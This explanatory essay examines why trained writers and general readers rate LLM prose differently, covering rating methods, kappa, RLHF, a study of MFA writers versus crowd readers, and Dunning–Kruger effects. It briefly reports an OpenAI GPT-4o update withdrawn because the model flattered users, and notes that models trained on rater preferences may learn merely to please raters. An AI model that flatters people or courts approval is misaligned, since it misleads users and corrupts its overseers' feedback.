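# Why people's judgement of LLM writing quality depends on their own skill in the domain

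## How writing is judged and how language models learn from the judgements

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Their developers depend on people to say which texts are good, but people disagree. Readers who write well, or who work with the kind of text in question, tend to rate machine-written prose lower than other readers do. Two invented passages about the same event show how two readers can disagree.

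> The old hardware store had always been more than a place to buy tools. For generations it stood at the heart of the community, its worn wooden floors holding the memories of everyone who had walked through its doors. When it finally closed, the town lost not just a business, but a part of itself.

> Kessler's sold nails by weight right up to the end. Everybody knew the scale ran two ounces heavy, so Dale would weigh them out and then throw in another handful. The week it shut, I went in and bought hinges, though I didn't have a door for them.

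Someone with no practice in writing may well prefer the first. It is grammatical, it flows, it has a beginning and an end, and the feeling is plain. The second has a clumsy sentence in the middle, never introduces Dale, and stops on a purchase that makes no sense. A practised writer is likelier to notice that the first passage would fit any shop in any town. In the second, the same writer finds a small dishonesty that the whole town put up with, a shopman who made up for it, and a customer who is grieving and doesn't mention it. (The hinges may still strike that writer as a little neat.)

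Surface features are properties that a reader can see without expertise, such as grammar, smoothness, length, tidy structure and a confident tone. They are real merits, but a text can have all of them and few others.

A rater is a person who scores or compares texts for a study or a company. Many papers use "annotator" or "labeler" instead. A skilled rater has training or professional practice in the kind of text being judged. A general reader has neither, and usually comes from an online recruitment site. Skill is specific to a domain, so a novelist is a general reader when judging hospital discharge letters. Researchers apply the distinction loosely. For example, the 36 "experts in writing" hired for *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models compose text, needed only a bachelor's degree, and seven of them came from engineering and computing.

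### Ways of collecting a judgement

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. About a quarter of the papers used yes-or-no questions. Pairwise comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two texts, and scales from "disagree" to "agree" each appeared in 22% of the papers, and numerical scores appeared in 21%.

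Raters use the same scoring scale in very different ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' aesthetic judgements both as scores and as pairwise comparisons. On the five-point scale, one rater's average was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. A 4 from one person and a 3 from another may express the same opinion. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, and in this study the raters' rankings were closer together when they judged pairs. However, a choice between two texts doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either is any good.

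Raters can also mark errors in the text by highlighting the faulty words and naming the fault. This takes longer, and it requires them to identify specific errors.

Any of these methods can be used in a blind evaluation, in which nobody tells the rater who or what wrote the text. A rater who knows the typical features of machine writing can still guess from the prose.

### What "reliable" can mean

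People call raters "reliable" when each rater gives the same answer to a repeated question, when different raters agree with each other, or when their answers match an outside standard. A group of raters can easily be reliable in one of these senses without the others.

Researchers usually test a rater's consistency by asking some questions twice. In a small pairwise task about cause-and-effect statements, *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) found that raters were 90.5% consistent with themselves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check without repeats, in which a rater who puts A above B and B above C should also put A above C. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend repeats to companies that buy ratings, because preference questions have no correct answers to check the ratings against. A rater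 who flips coins will match their own earlier answers only half the time. But repeats catch only carelessness, so a rater who always picks the longer text will pass perfectly.

Agreement between raters is harder to interpret because some of it is luck. If two people judge 100 pairs by flipping coins, they will agree on about 50. The usual correction, kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two raters who agree on 75 of the 100 pairs are 25 above chance out of a possible 50, so their kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

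Agreement between judges is often lower than the raw percentages suggest once chance is accounted for. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers to research questions. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). *RAVEL*'s writing experts reached 0.71 when they scored essays and other compositions, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

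Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is far more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, one rater accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was exactly 0 because raters with those acceptance rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers with more than one rater report agreement at all, so readers often can't make this check.

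Agreement between raters also depends on what they are judging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar pairs of model answers were. Individual raters were consistent when a pair came back later in reversed order. Agreement between raters, measured with a statistic related to kappa that suits graded scales, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters were judging similarity rather than quality, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that strangers agree most easily about surface features.

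Judgements are easiest to compare with an outside standard when there is a fact to check. When raters marked errors in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), their agreement was 0.81 on which systems got facts wrong but around zero on "misleading" passages. For literary or persuasive prose, the only available standard is often the judgement of skilled raters, and whether that counts as a standard is disputed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that disagreement between raters can come from genuine difference, or from two views both being plausible, and that researchers lose information when they treat it as error. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that low agreement is a warning if raters stand in for the designers or give evidence about a fact, but not if they represent the public's preferences,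 because there is no reason to expect such raters to agree.

### Noise and bias

Suppose a text deserves 6 out of 10, and five raters give it 4, 8, 5, 7 and 6. Some scores are too high and others too low, but they average 6. These errors are noise, and their effect on the average shrinks as more ratings are added. Now suppose each rater adds two points because the text reads smoothly. The scores become 6, 10, 7, 9 and 8, and the average rises to 8. This shared error is bias, and adding more raters of the same kind would make the 8 look more certain without bringing it closer to 6. The spread of scores hasn't changed, so measuring how much the raters agree can't reveal the extra two points. Someone outside the group has to supply the correct score, which is impossible if the merit of prose is purely a matter of taste.

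Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI experiment, compared its hired raters with its researchers. Single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of pairs, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them on 77%, so some of the original disagreement was noise. The rest may not be bias, because the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs.

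*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives a clearer case of bias. Crowd workers and experts judged the same supportive messages. Agreement between the two groups was weak (a median kappa of 0.33, with partial credit for near misses). The crowd workers also gave systematically higher ratings than the experts, a gap that hiring more crowd workers would not have closed.

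### From preferences to a changed model

The distinction matters beyond academic studies because developers train models on people's judgements, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In outline, it has four steps.

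1. The language model writes several answers to the same request, and raters put them in order. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine at a time.
2. The developer turns the rankings into preference data, a record of which answer people chose over which. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer may take a majority vote.
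3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes in a request and an answer and gives out a single number, and training adjusts it, by a formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability of being chosen, until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The language model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure alters the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

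Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, and developers increasingly use other models for part of the rating. But the original method had a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size.

In the fourth step, a reward model trained to predict the raters' preferences does all the judging. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 requests with no human labels. The predictions carried over fairly well to new raters. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters in the same pool 69.6% of the time. This shows that the raters had something in common, but not whether it was good judgement or a weakness for smooth prose. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language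 Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings trained it, since success would prove only that the model had learned to please them.

### Who the raters have been

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about training their models, about half lived in Southeast Asia, three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI favoured applicants whose judgements matched those of its researchers. For its main early experiment the same year, Anthropic recruited American crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later from Upwork. It looked for people who held varied and sophisticated conversations with the model and,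 as Coyne notes, did not select them for agreement with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT's method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

Users also rate answers when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added those clicks to the training signals for an update of its GPT-4o model that April. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI went with the users, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. The clicks were one of several changes, so they don't fully explain the flattery, but the split between testers and users resembles the wider disagreement between practised judges and ordinary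 users.

Developers disclose much less about raters in recent documents than they did in the early papers, and the best information now comes from journalists. OpenAI still has "thousands and thousands of contractors" improving its models, according to Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Specialists have joined the crowd workers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that one supplier of training data, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, and that many of them are white-collar professionals teaching models their own jobs. It is unclear how much of that money goes towards judging prose.

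### Three explanations

Suppose a general reader prefers the tidy passage about the hardware store, and a novelist prefers Kessler's. The general reader may lack the skill to see how Kessler's passage works. If so, the preference is a bias, and adding more readers of the same kind won't correct it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* suggests that its crowd workers may have a similar limitation, since people who cannot write a highly empathic message may also fail to recognise one.

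It may instead be a difference of taste. The general reader may see the issue with the scale and still prefer a clear, warm paragraph, in which case neither reader is mistaken.

Or the novelist may have recognised the first passage as the sort of thing a machine writes and marked it down because they dislike machine authorship, in which case the bias would be the expert's.

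## An experiment in which trained writers and general readers chose opposite texts

The hardware store passages are invented, but real readers have split similarly. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed trained writers and general readers pairs of short literary texts, one by a person and one by a model. The trained writers usually thought the person's text was better written, while the general readers leaned towards the model's. When the researchers then trained a model on the books of each author it had to imitate, both groups preferred the model's text. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its latest version, from November 2026, has a much larger sample of general readers.

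### Writing and judging the texts

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The brief for each author contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. The task was to write a new version of that passage in the author's voice, using no more than 450 words.

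Twenty-eight writers wrote the human excerpts, at $75 an excerpt and with no time limit. All but one had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, mostly at leading American programmes. Three of them worked on each author, producing 150 excerpts in total.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same briefs, using in-context prompting, which relies on instructions and examples alone, without further training. They paired each human excerpt with one model's version of the same passage. All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results for prompted text are out of date.

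The second part of the experiment used fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a chosen set of texts. The researchers bought e-books by 30 of the living authors, cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each piece. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's words, leaving the test passage out of the training set. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

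The 28 writers also served as the skilled raters, though none judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college-educated people born in Britain or the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They chose which text was better written and, with the original passage on screen, which was closer to it in style and voice. All raters judged blind and had to give reasons. They made 10,920 judgements, including 1,440 by the trained writers.

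### The odds ratios

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a text that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human text.

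On quality, the odds ratio for prompted text was 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. These figures look more extreme than the choices behind them because of how Chakrabarty and colleagues set up their data. They recorded each judgement as two rows, one for each text in the pair, so the ratio compares the AI text's odds of being chosen with the human text's. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human text's are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives the square of the AI text's odds, (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

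The square root of each ratio gives the odds of choosing the AI text. The square root of 0.133 is 0.365, and 0.365 divided by 1.365 is 0.27, so the trained writers chose the AI text about 27% of the time. The same calculation turns 1.82 into 57%. It also reproduces the paper's own probabilities for fine-tuned text, 0.58 and 0.70, from the ratios of 1.87 and 5.42. Reading 0.13 as ordinary odds would wrongly put the trained writers' share at 12%. The supplement's description of a "6–8 fold preference for human writing" could lead readers to make this mistake. On quality, the trained writers chose the human text 2.7 times as often as the AI text.

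The shares of judgements that went to the AI text, with the odds ratios in brackets, were:

| Question | Raters | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Quality | General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| Style | Trained writers | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Style | General readers | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper about the same writers and excerpts, reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases, whereas the table implies 73%. The 82.7% is a share of pairs, each decided by a majority of three experts, and majority voting enlarges a preference. If three readers each have a 73% chance of choosing the human text, and choose independently, all three will choose it about 38.9% of the time and exactly two will choose it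 43.2% of the time, so it will win 82.1% of the pairs. Real votes aren't independent, because some pairs are easier than others, so the close match is partly luck.

### Agreement within each group

The trained writers agreed with each other fairly well, with kappas between 0.41 and 0.67 across the two questions and the two parts of the experiment. The general readers barely agreed (0.08 to 0.26), so the 57% reflects a slight preference in a group whose members often chose differently.

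The general readers preferred the AI texts 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With 2,850 judgements on the quality of prompted text, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones.

The averages don't show how sharply the two groups disagreed about individual models. On quality, general readers chose GPT-4o's texts 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. Trained writers chose Claude's 43% of the time, close enough to half that they may have had no real preference, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19%. A developer who relied on general readers to choose between GPT-4o and Claude would have seen little difference and missed the wide gap that trained writers saw.

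### After fine-tuning

The trained writers chose the AI version 27% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% of the time after it. This reversal attracted the most attention, as in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), but much of the disagreement between the groups remained. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who had 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. A clear difference appears with 516 general readers, who chose the AI text in 70% of their quality judgements, 12 points more than the trained writers.

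Some of the AI's advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the texts. Fine-tuned models sometimes make grammatical errors, so the researchers had GPT-4o correct these and any "awkward construction" before the judging. They also generated a new text when the first one left out part of the summary. They didn't correct the human excerpts, and at least one still had the misspelling "fanatasizing" when readers saw it. Anyone who judged by surface features would have noticed the difference.

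Results also varied widely by author. Across all readers, most of them general readers, the AI text won 93% of the quality judgements for Cheryl Strayed and 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro. On style, the imitation of Tony Tulathimutte won only 18%. But there was only one fine-tuned text per author, so we can't tell whether a result reflects how hard the author is to imitate or how good that one attempt was.

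### The reasons readers gave

One passage chosen for imitation, by Tulathimutte, is about a man called Kant who comes out by email to everyone he knows and finds that nobody much minds. Writing from the brief, GPT-4o compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and ended by explaining that Kant's story had no villain and no fight. All three trained writers preferred the human version. They objected to GPT-4o's similes, and two complained that its ending repeated what was already clear.

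The fine-tuned model's version was crowded, rude, funny and full of internet slang. All three trained writers preferred it to the same human excerpt and praised its voice. A general reader who saw this pair chose the human excerpt, liking its simple language and complaining of having to reread the AI text. Other readers chose AI text for similar reasons.

This reader's criteria were typical. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised texts for flowing well, being organised or being easy to follow. They said when a passage moved them but seldom explained how. One who read an imitation of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. Trained writers wrote more (126 words on average, against 79), quoted particular lines, and discussed the narrator's point of view and whether an image suited the character.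 Different writers often picked out the same line.

Two features of the experiment may have widened this contrast. First, the quality question told readers to consider coherence, fluency ("natural and smooth writing") and effectiveness, so general readers who praised the flow were partly following instructions, though trained writers with the same instructions looked beyond fluency. Second, the trained writers had more reason to be careful, because they earned $75 for ten quality comparisons while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Some of the apparent difference in skill could therefore be a difference in effort. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two 400-word excerpts take around three minutes to read, so that rule would have excluded only the most careless readers.

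### The detector and the clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues also scored the excerpts with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be machine-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers modelled how this score related to readers' choices. Among prompted pairs, a trained writer's predicted chance of choosing a text for its quality fell from 69% at a score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. For general readers, it rose from 44% to 56%. Their choices on style did not vary with the score.

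The detector scores add little to the main result as evidence that trained writers penalise prose that sounds like a machine's. Nearly every human text scored close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI text close to 1, so the score is almost a label for who wrote the text. The effects are also nearly the same size. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the detector score lowered the trained writers' preference by 2.01, and the difference between AI and human texts was 2.02. The penalty seems to disappear after fine-tuning, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned texts (3%) scored high, so the estimate for high scores is imprecise. A trained writer's chance of choosing such a text could be anywhere from 37% to 89%.

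The analysis of clichés is more informative because it concerns a feature of the text itself. A Claude model listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers reviewed the lists separately, counting a phrase only if both accepted it. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that are in these phrases. It rose with the detector score (a correlation of 0.60). The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. For prompted text, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector score and the trained writers' choices, or 25.4% when combined with two other measures of style. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

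Clichés account for about a quarter of the penalty that trained writers gave the prompted models. The rest may come from faults that nobody counted, such as the endings that explain too much, or from the writers recognising the text as machine-written and disliking it for that reason.

### Limits of the design

A 450-word excerpt can show a writer's sentences and voice but very little of plot, structure or character development, so readers' preferences between excerpts may not carry over to whole stories.

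Imitation is also an odd test of a writer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that people with MFA training may not be especially good at it, and one writer admitted treating the excerpts partly as paid work. The fine-tuned models also had the advantage of training on the imitated author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the brief contained, although the writers could choose whom to imitate and may have known the books. A fine-tuned model that beats an MFA student at sounding like Roxane Gay would not necessarily beat the same student writing in their own voice, or Gay herself.

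Finally, the trained writers were judging their peers. They came from a few American programmes with similar reading lists, and they may have favoured habits they had all learned there. One said in an interview that MFA students "have the same canon", and another saw little difference between how AI and the programmes homogenise writing. A panel of editors or critics who took no part in the writing would have been a better check.

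### How the three explanations fare

General readers rewarded polish, gave reasons to do with clarity, and agreed with one another less than trained writers did, as we would expect if they lack the skill to see what is wrong with a text. The style question offers the best support for this view because it asked about resemblance, which leaves less room for taste. With the original in front of them, general readers were evenly split between the prompted imitation and the human one, while trained writers chose the human one 71% of the time. But when fine-tuning produced a closer imitation, general readers chose it 80% of the time, so any lack of skill in judging style is only partial.

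The explanation is also consistent with the trained writers' change of mind, if the fine-tuned texts really were better. The remaining 12-point gap would then come from general readers giving more weight to surface features, which GPT-4o's corrections had improved.

A difference in taste explains the prompted results just as well. Perhaps the general readers noticed the spaghetti noodle and enjoyed it. Their low agreement would be expected if they wanted different things from a text, and the trained writers could have agreed more because they were taught to like the same things. But the results rule out the possibility that whatever pleases one group puts off the other. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's share of the quality judgements from 19% to 58% among trained writers, and from 62% to 70% among general readers. (The first figure in each case covers 50 authors and the second 30.) Both groups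 apparently liked the change, though it mattered far more to the trained writers. It may still be that everyone enjoys a distinctive voice but general readers care more about ease of reading. Testing this requires profiles of what individual readers value, which other datasets provide.

Dislike of machine authorship would explain why the trained writers' preference for human text disappeared along with the signs of machine writing. Nobody told them which texts were whose, but they knew that AI researchers had hired them and could have guessed that models were involved. At least one wanted to choose the human text. This writer was disappointed to have chosen the AI and said in an interview after learning the results, "You want to always be picking the person." The trained writers' judgements of quality and style were also more strongly correlated for prompted text (0.64) than for fine-tuned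 text (0.39). Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the writers were noticing signs of AI in the style and marking down the quality as well.

The differences between models are evidence against this explanation. Pangram flagged almost all the prompted texts as AI-written, yet the trained writers chose Claude's more than twice as often as GPT-4o's or Gemini's. If they had simply penalised AI authorship, they would have chosen all three models' texts about equally often, unless people find Claude harder to recognise than a detector does. The writers' dislike of AI text also doesn't explain why general readers chose it more than half the time. Explaining that would require another assumption, either that the prompted texts were slightly better or that general readers had a weakness of their own.

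The reversal can't show why practised readers changed their preference, because fine-tuning changed two things at once. It removed the clichés and other signs by which they might recognise machine writing, and it gave the prose a voice they might admire. Separating the two effects requires experiments that keep the text the same and change only the named author.

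## First explanation: judging writing takes much of the skill of writing it

When GPT-4o compared a man's weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, the trained writers saw a simile that didn't work. A general reader may notice only that the passage has a simile, as good writing often does. On this explanation, the general reader doesn't know enough to see the fault.

The knowledge people need to do a task well is often the knowledge they need to judge whether anyone has done it well. Someone who doesn't know that a plural subject takes a plural verb will write the wrong verb and also miss the mistake in other people's sentences. This is the best-known modern form of an old idea, and *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested it on students at Cornell University. *Pseudoexpertise* notes an earlier version in Plato's *Charmides*, where only a real doctor can unmask a fake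 one.

The "Dunning–Kruger effect" usually refers to incompetent people overrating themselves. The same work has less famous findings about how people judge others, which matter more for rating prose.

### Marking other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. For each question, the students either kept the underlined part of a sentence or chose one of four replacements. They then estimated how many questions they had got right and how they ranked in the class. The bottom quarter, 17 people, got 9.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.9. They thought they had beaten 61% of the class, when they had beaten about 10%. The top quarter, 19 people, estimated their number of right answers almost perfectly but underestimated their rank.

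Four to six weeks later, both groups marked five classmates' tests, deciding for themselves how many answers were right. The students knew that the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The bottom students' marks were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the top students.

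Kruger and Dunning then showed the students their own tests again and asked for new estimates. After seeing how much weaker their classmates were, the top students raised their estimated rank from about the 70th percentile to the 80th. The bottom students had read several tests better than their own, but they didn't lower their estimates. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) cites a similar result among medical students. After they watched videos of other students interviewing patients, the best students revised their opinion of their own interviews, but the worst didn't.

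The marking study had only 36 markers, so a gap in correlation this large would turn up by chance almost one time in twenty. Also, unlike most questions about prose, grammar questions have right answers.

Another of the 1999 studies comes closer to literary judgement. Sixty-five students rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The students who agreed least with the comedians still thought they were slightly better than average at recognising what's funny. But the "right" answers here were the tastes of eight comedians, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one of them for disagreeing with the rest. They conceded that humour may be in the eye of the beholder, which is partly why they went on to test logic and grammar. Prose probably falls somewhere between jokes and grammar. (Translation, which professionals and crowd workers have both rated,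 is nearer to grammar.)

### Why excellent work is harder to spot than poor work

In SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview, Dunning described a later experiment in which people took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated other students' scores. Everyone could tell that the student who got 4 out of 20 had done badly, but they thought the student who got all 20 right had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accuracy didn't make their estimates more accurate. So paying the general readers as much as the MFA writers were paid might have made them more careful without making them better judges.

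Dunning's explanation is that people who see an answer different from their own assume that it's wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce his result. Suppose that each question has five options and that markers use their own answers as the key. Suppose also that people's wrong answers fall evenly across the four wrong options. If the marker gets a share *g* of the questions right and the test-taker gets a share *c* right, the share of matching answers will be, on average:

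*gc* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)/4

The first part covers the questions that both got right, and the second covers those where both chose the same wrong option. On a test of 20 questions, the markers would give these marks:

| Marker's own score | Mark for a test with 4 right | Mark for a test with 12 right | Mark for a test with 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 18 | 4 | 11 | 18 |

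Every marker gives the worst test the correct score, because its score of 4 is what guessing would earn, and guesses match anyone's answers a fifth of the time. Each marker gives a perfect test the score that marker would earn by taking it. The weakest marker's scores for the worst test and a perfect one are only four marks apart, so a good test and an excellent one get similar scores.

Real markers aren't this mechanical, and people often make the same mistakes. Still, the students in Kruger and Dunning's logic study averaged 12.9 out of 20. Markers with that average would give a perfect test about 13, close to what Dunning reported.

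Dunning's group has called this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan prophet who told the truth and wasn't believed. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, points out that it can cause the "wisdom of crowds" to fail, because pooling many opinions doesn't help when too few people recognise the best idea.

Readers of prose have no answer key either, but they have some sense of how a passage should go. When a writer departs from it, an unskilled reader may not be able to tell whether the change is for better or worse. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes the same problem in teams, where colleagues see the best member's decisions as potential mistakes. In the Kessler's passage, the narrator buys hinges without having a door for them, and a reader who would have ended with the town's loss could easily take this for a mistake. The general reader who complained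 about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace may have misjudged them in the same way.

If the asymmetry holds for prose, general readers should be good at rejecting text that is ungrammatical or becomes incoherent halfway through. Their ratings would have been most useful when language models still made those mistakes. They would become less useful as the models improved, because raters would more often be choosing between texts they couldn't have written.

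### Richards's unsigned poems

In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards tried something similar with literature at Cambridge, and published the results as *Practical Criticism* (1929). He handed out thirteen poems without the poets' names, and gave readers a week to write down what they thought. Most were undergraduates studying English, so they had more training than the average reader.

Many of them judged the poems badly, at least by Richards's standards. Poems by John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence each drew more dislike than approval, while one by G. A. Studdert Kennedy, an army chaplain known for popular wartime verse, was well liked. Many readers also couldn't work out a poem's plain meaning.

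Richards blamed some of the bad judgements on "stock responses". Readers already have feelings about death, childhood or home, and a poem on one of these subjects triggers them whether or not the writing justifies them. The first hardware store passage could work this way, since it mentions generations, worn floors and the heart of the community, and a willing reader supplies the feeling.

The experiment is weak evidence that the readers lacked skill, to the extent that Richards himself decided which poems were good. Hopkins's poems had come out as a book only in 1918, and admiring them depended partly on belonging to a certain literary generation. A 2024 experiment in which non-experts preferred a model's poems to those of famous poets raises the same doubt, since their preference may reflect different taste rather than less skill. But failing to follow a poem's plain sense isn't a matter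 of taste, and a reader who has misunderstood a poem can't judge it well.

### Why polished machine text is a hard case

Relying on surface features is often sensible. Suppose an employer can't judge the thinking in job applicants' letters, and so prefers smooth letters to clumsy ones. Suppose also that 80% of the smooth letters and 30% of the clumsy ones are well thought out. If the employer compares one letter of each kind, the smooth letter will be the only well-thought-out one in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and the clumsy letter will be in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). So when only one of the two letters is well thought out, the employer picks it about nine times in ten.

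Now suppose that a language model writes the smooth letters, and only 30% of them are well thought out. The employer's rule is then right only half the time. If the model's letters are worse than that, the rule will be wrong more often than right. The employer is reading as before, but smoothness no longer indicates care, because the model writes smoothly even when the content is poor.

Ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, can affect people's judgement even when they aren't using it as a clue. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easy-to-read ones true. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people thought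 "woes unite foes" was a more accurate saying than "woes unite enemies". The difference largely went away when the researchers told people to separate the claim from its wording. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced the simple words in application essays with long ones, and readers thought less of the applicants.

These experiments used single sentences or short essays, and the effects on judgements of truth are small. The results also don't explain on their own why skilled and unskilled raters disagree, since skilled raters find smooth prose easy to read too. Skilled raters must be judging by something else that offsets the effect of this ease.

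People who score model answers seem to reward answers for looking good. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored LLM answers over three rounds. They tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which made errors easier to miss. The result doesn't show that less skilled evaluators do this more.

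Training affects which faults people notice. Dunning cites a study in which first-year nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. Of the mistakes their instructors saw, the students caught 92% of those involving gloves but only 15% of those involving swabs. Something similar may happen with writing. Schools teach spelling, grammar and paragraphing, and most readers can find faults in those. Far fewer people have had a teacher point out that a graceful sentence had no content.

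Unskilled raters are also unlikely to decline to judge writing. Dunning argues that people claim knowledge they don't have when they know just enough to put together a plausible answer. Few people would offer to perform heart surgery, but many football fans think they could manage their team. Nearly everyone who can read also writes messages and emails, which gives them enough experience to form an opinion of a paragraph.

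### A rater who weighs polish and substance

A simple model shows how a rater who partly misses the substance of a text can have a steady preference for the worse one. Give every text one score out of 10 for polish, meaning its surface features, and another for substance, meaning everything that takes skill to see. The rater's overall score is a weighted sum:

score = *w* × substance + (1 − *w*) × polish

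The weight *w* is the share of the judgement that depends on substance. Suppose text A scores 9 for polish and 4 for substance, while text B scores 6 for polish and 8 for substance.

A skilled rater with a *w* of 0.7 gives A a score of 5.5 (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9) and B a score of 7.4, and prefers B. An unskilled rater with a *w* of 0.2 gives A a score of 8.0 and B a score of 6.4, and prefers A. The preference switches at a *w* of 3/7 (about 0.43). The unskilled rater would give the same answer next week, because the preference comes from a low *w* rather than from confusion or carelessness.

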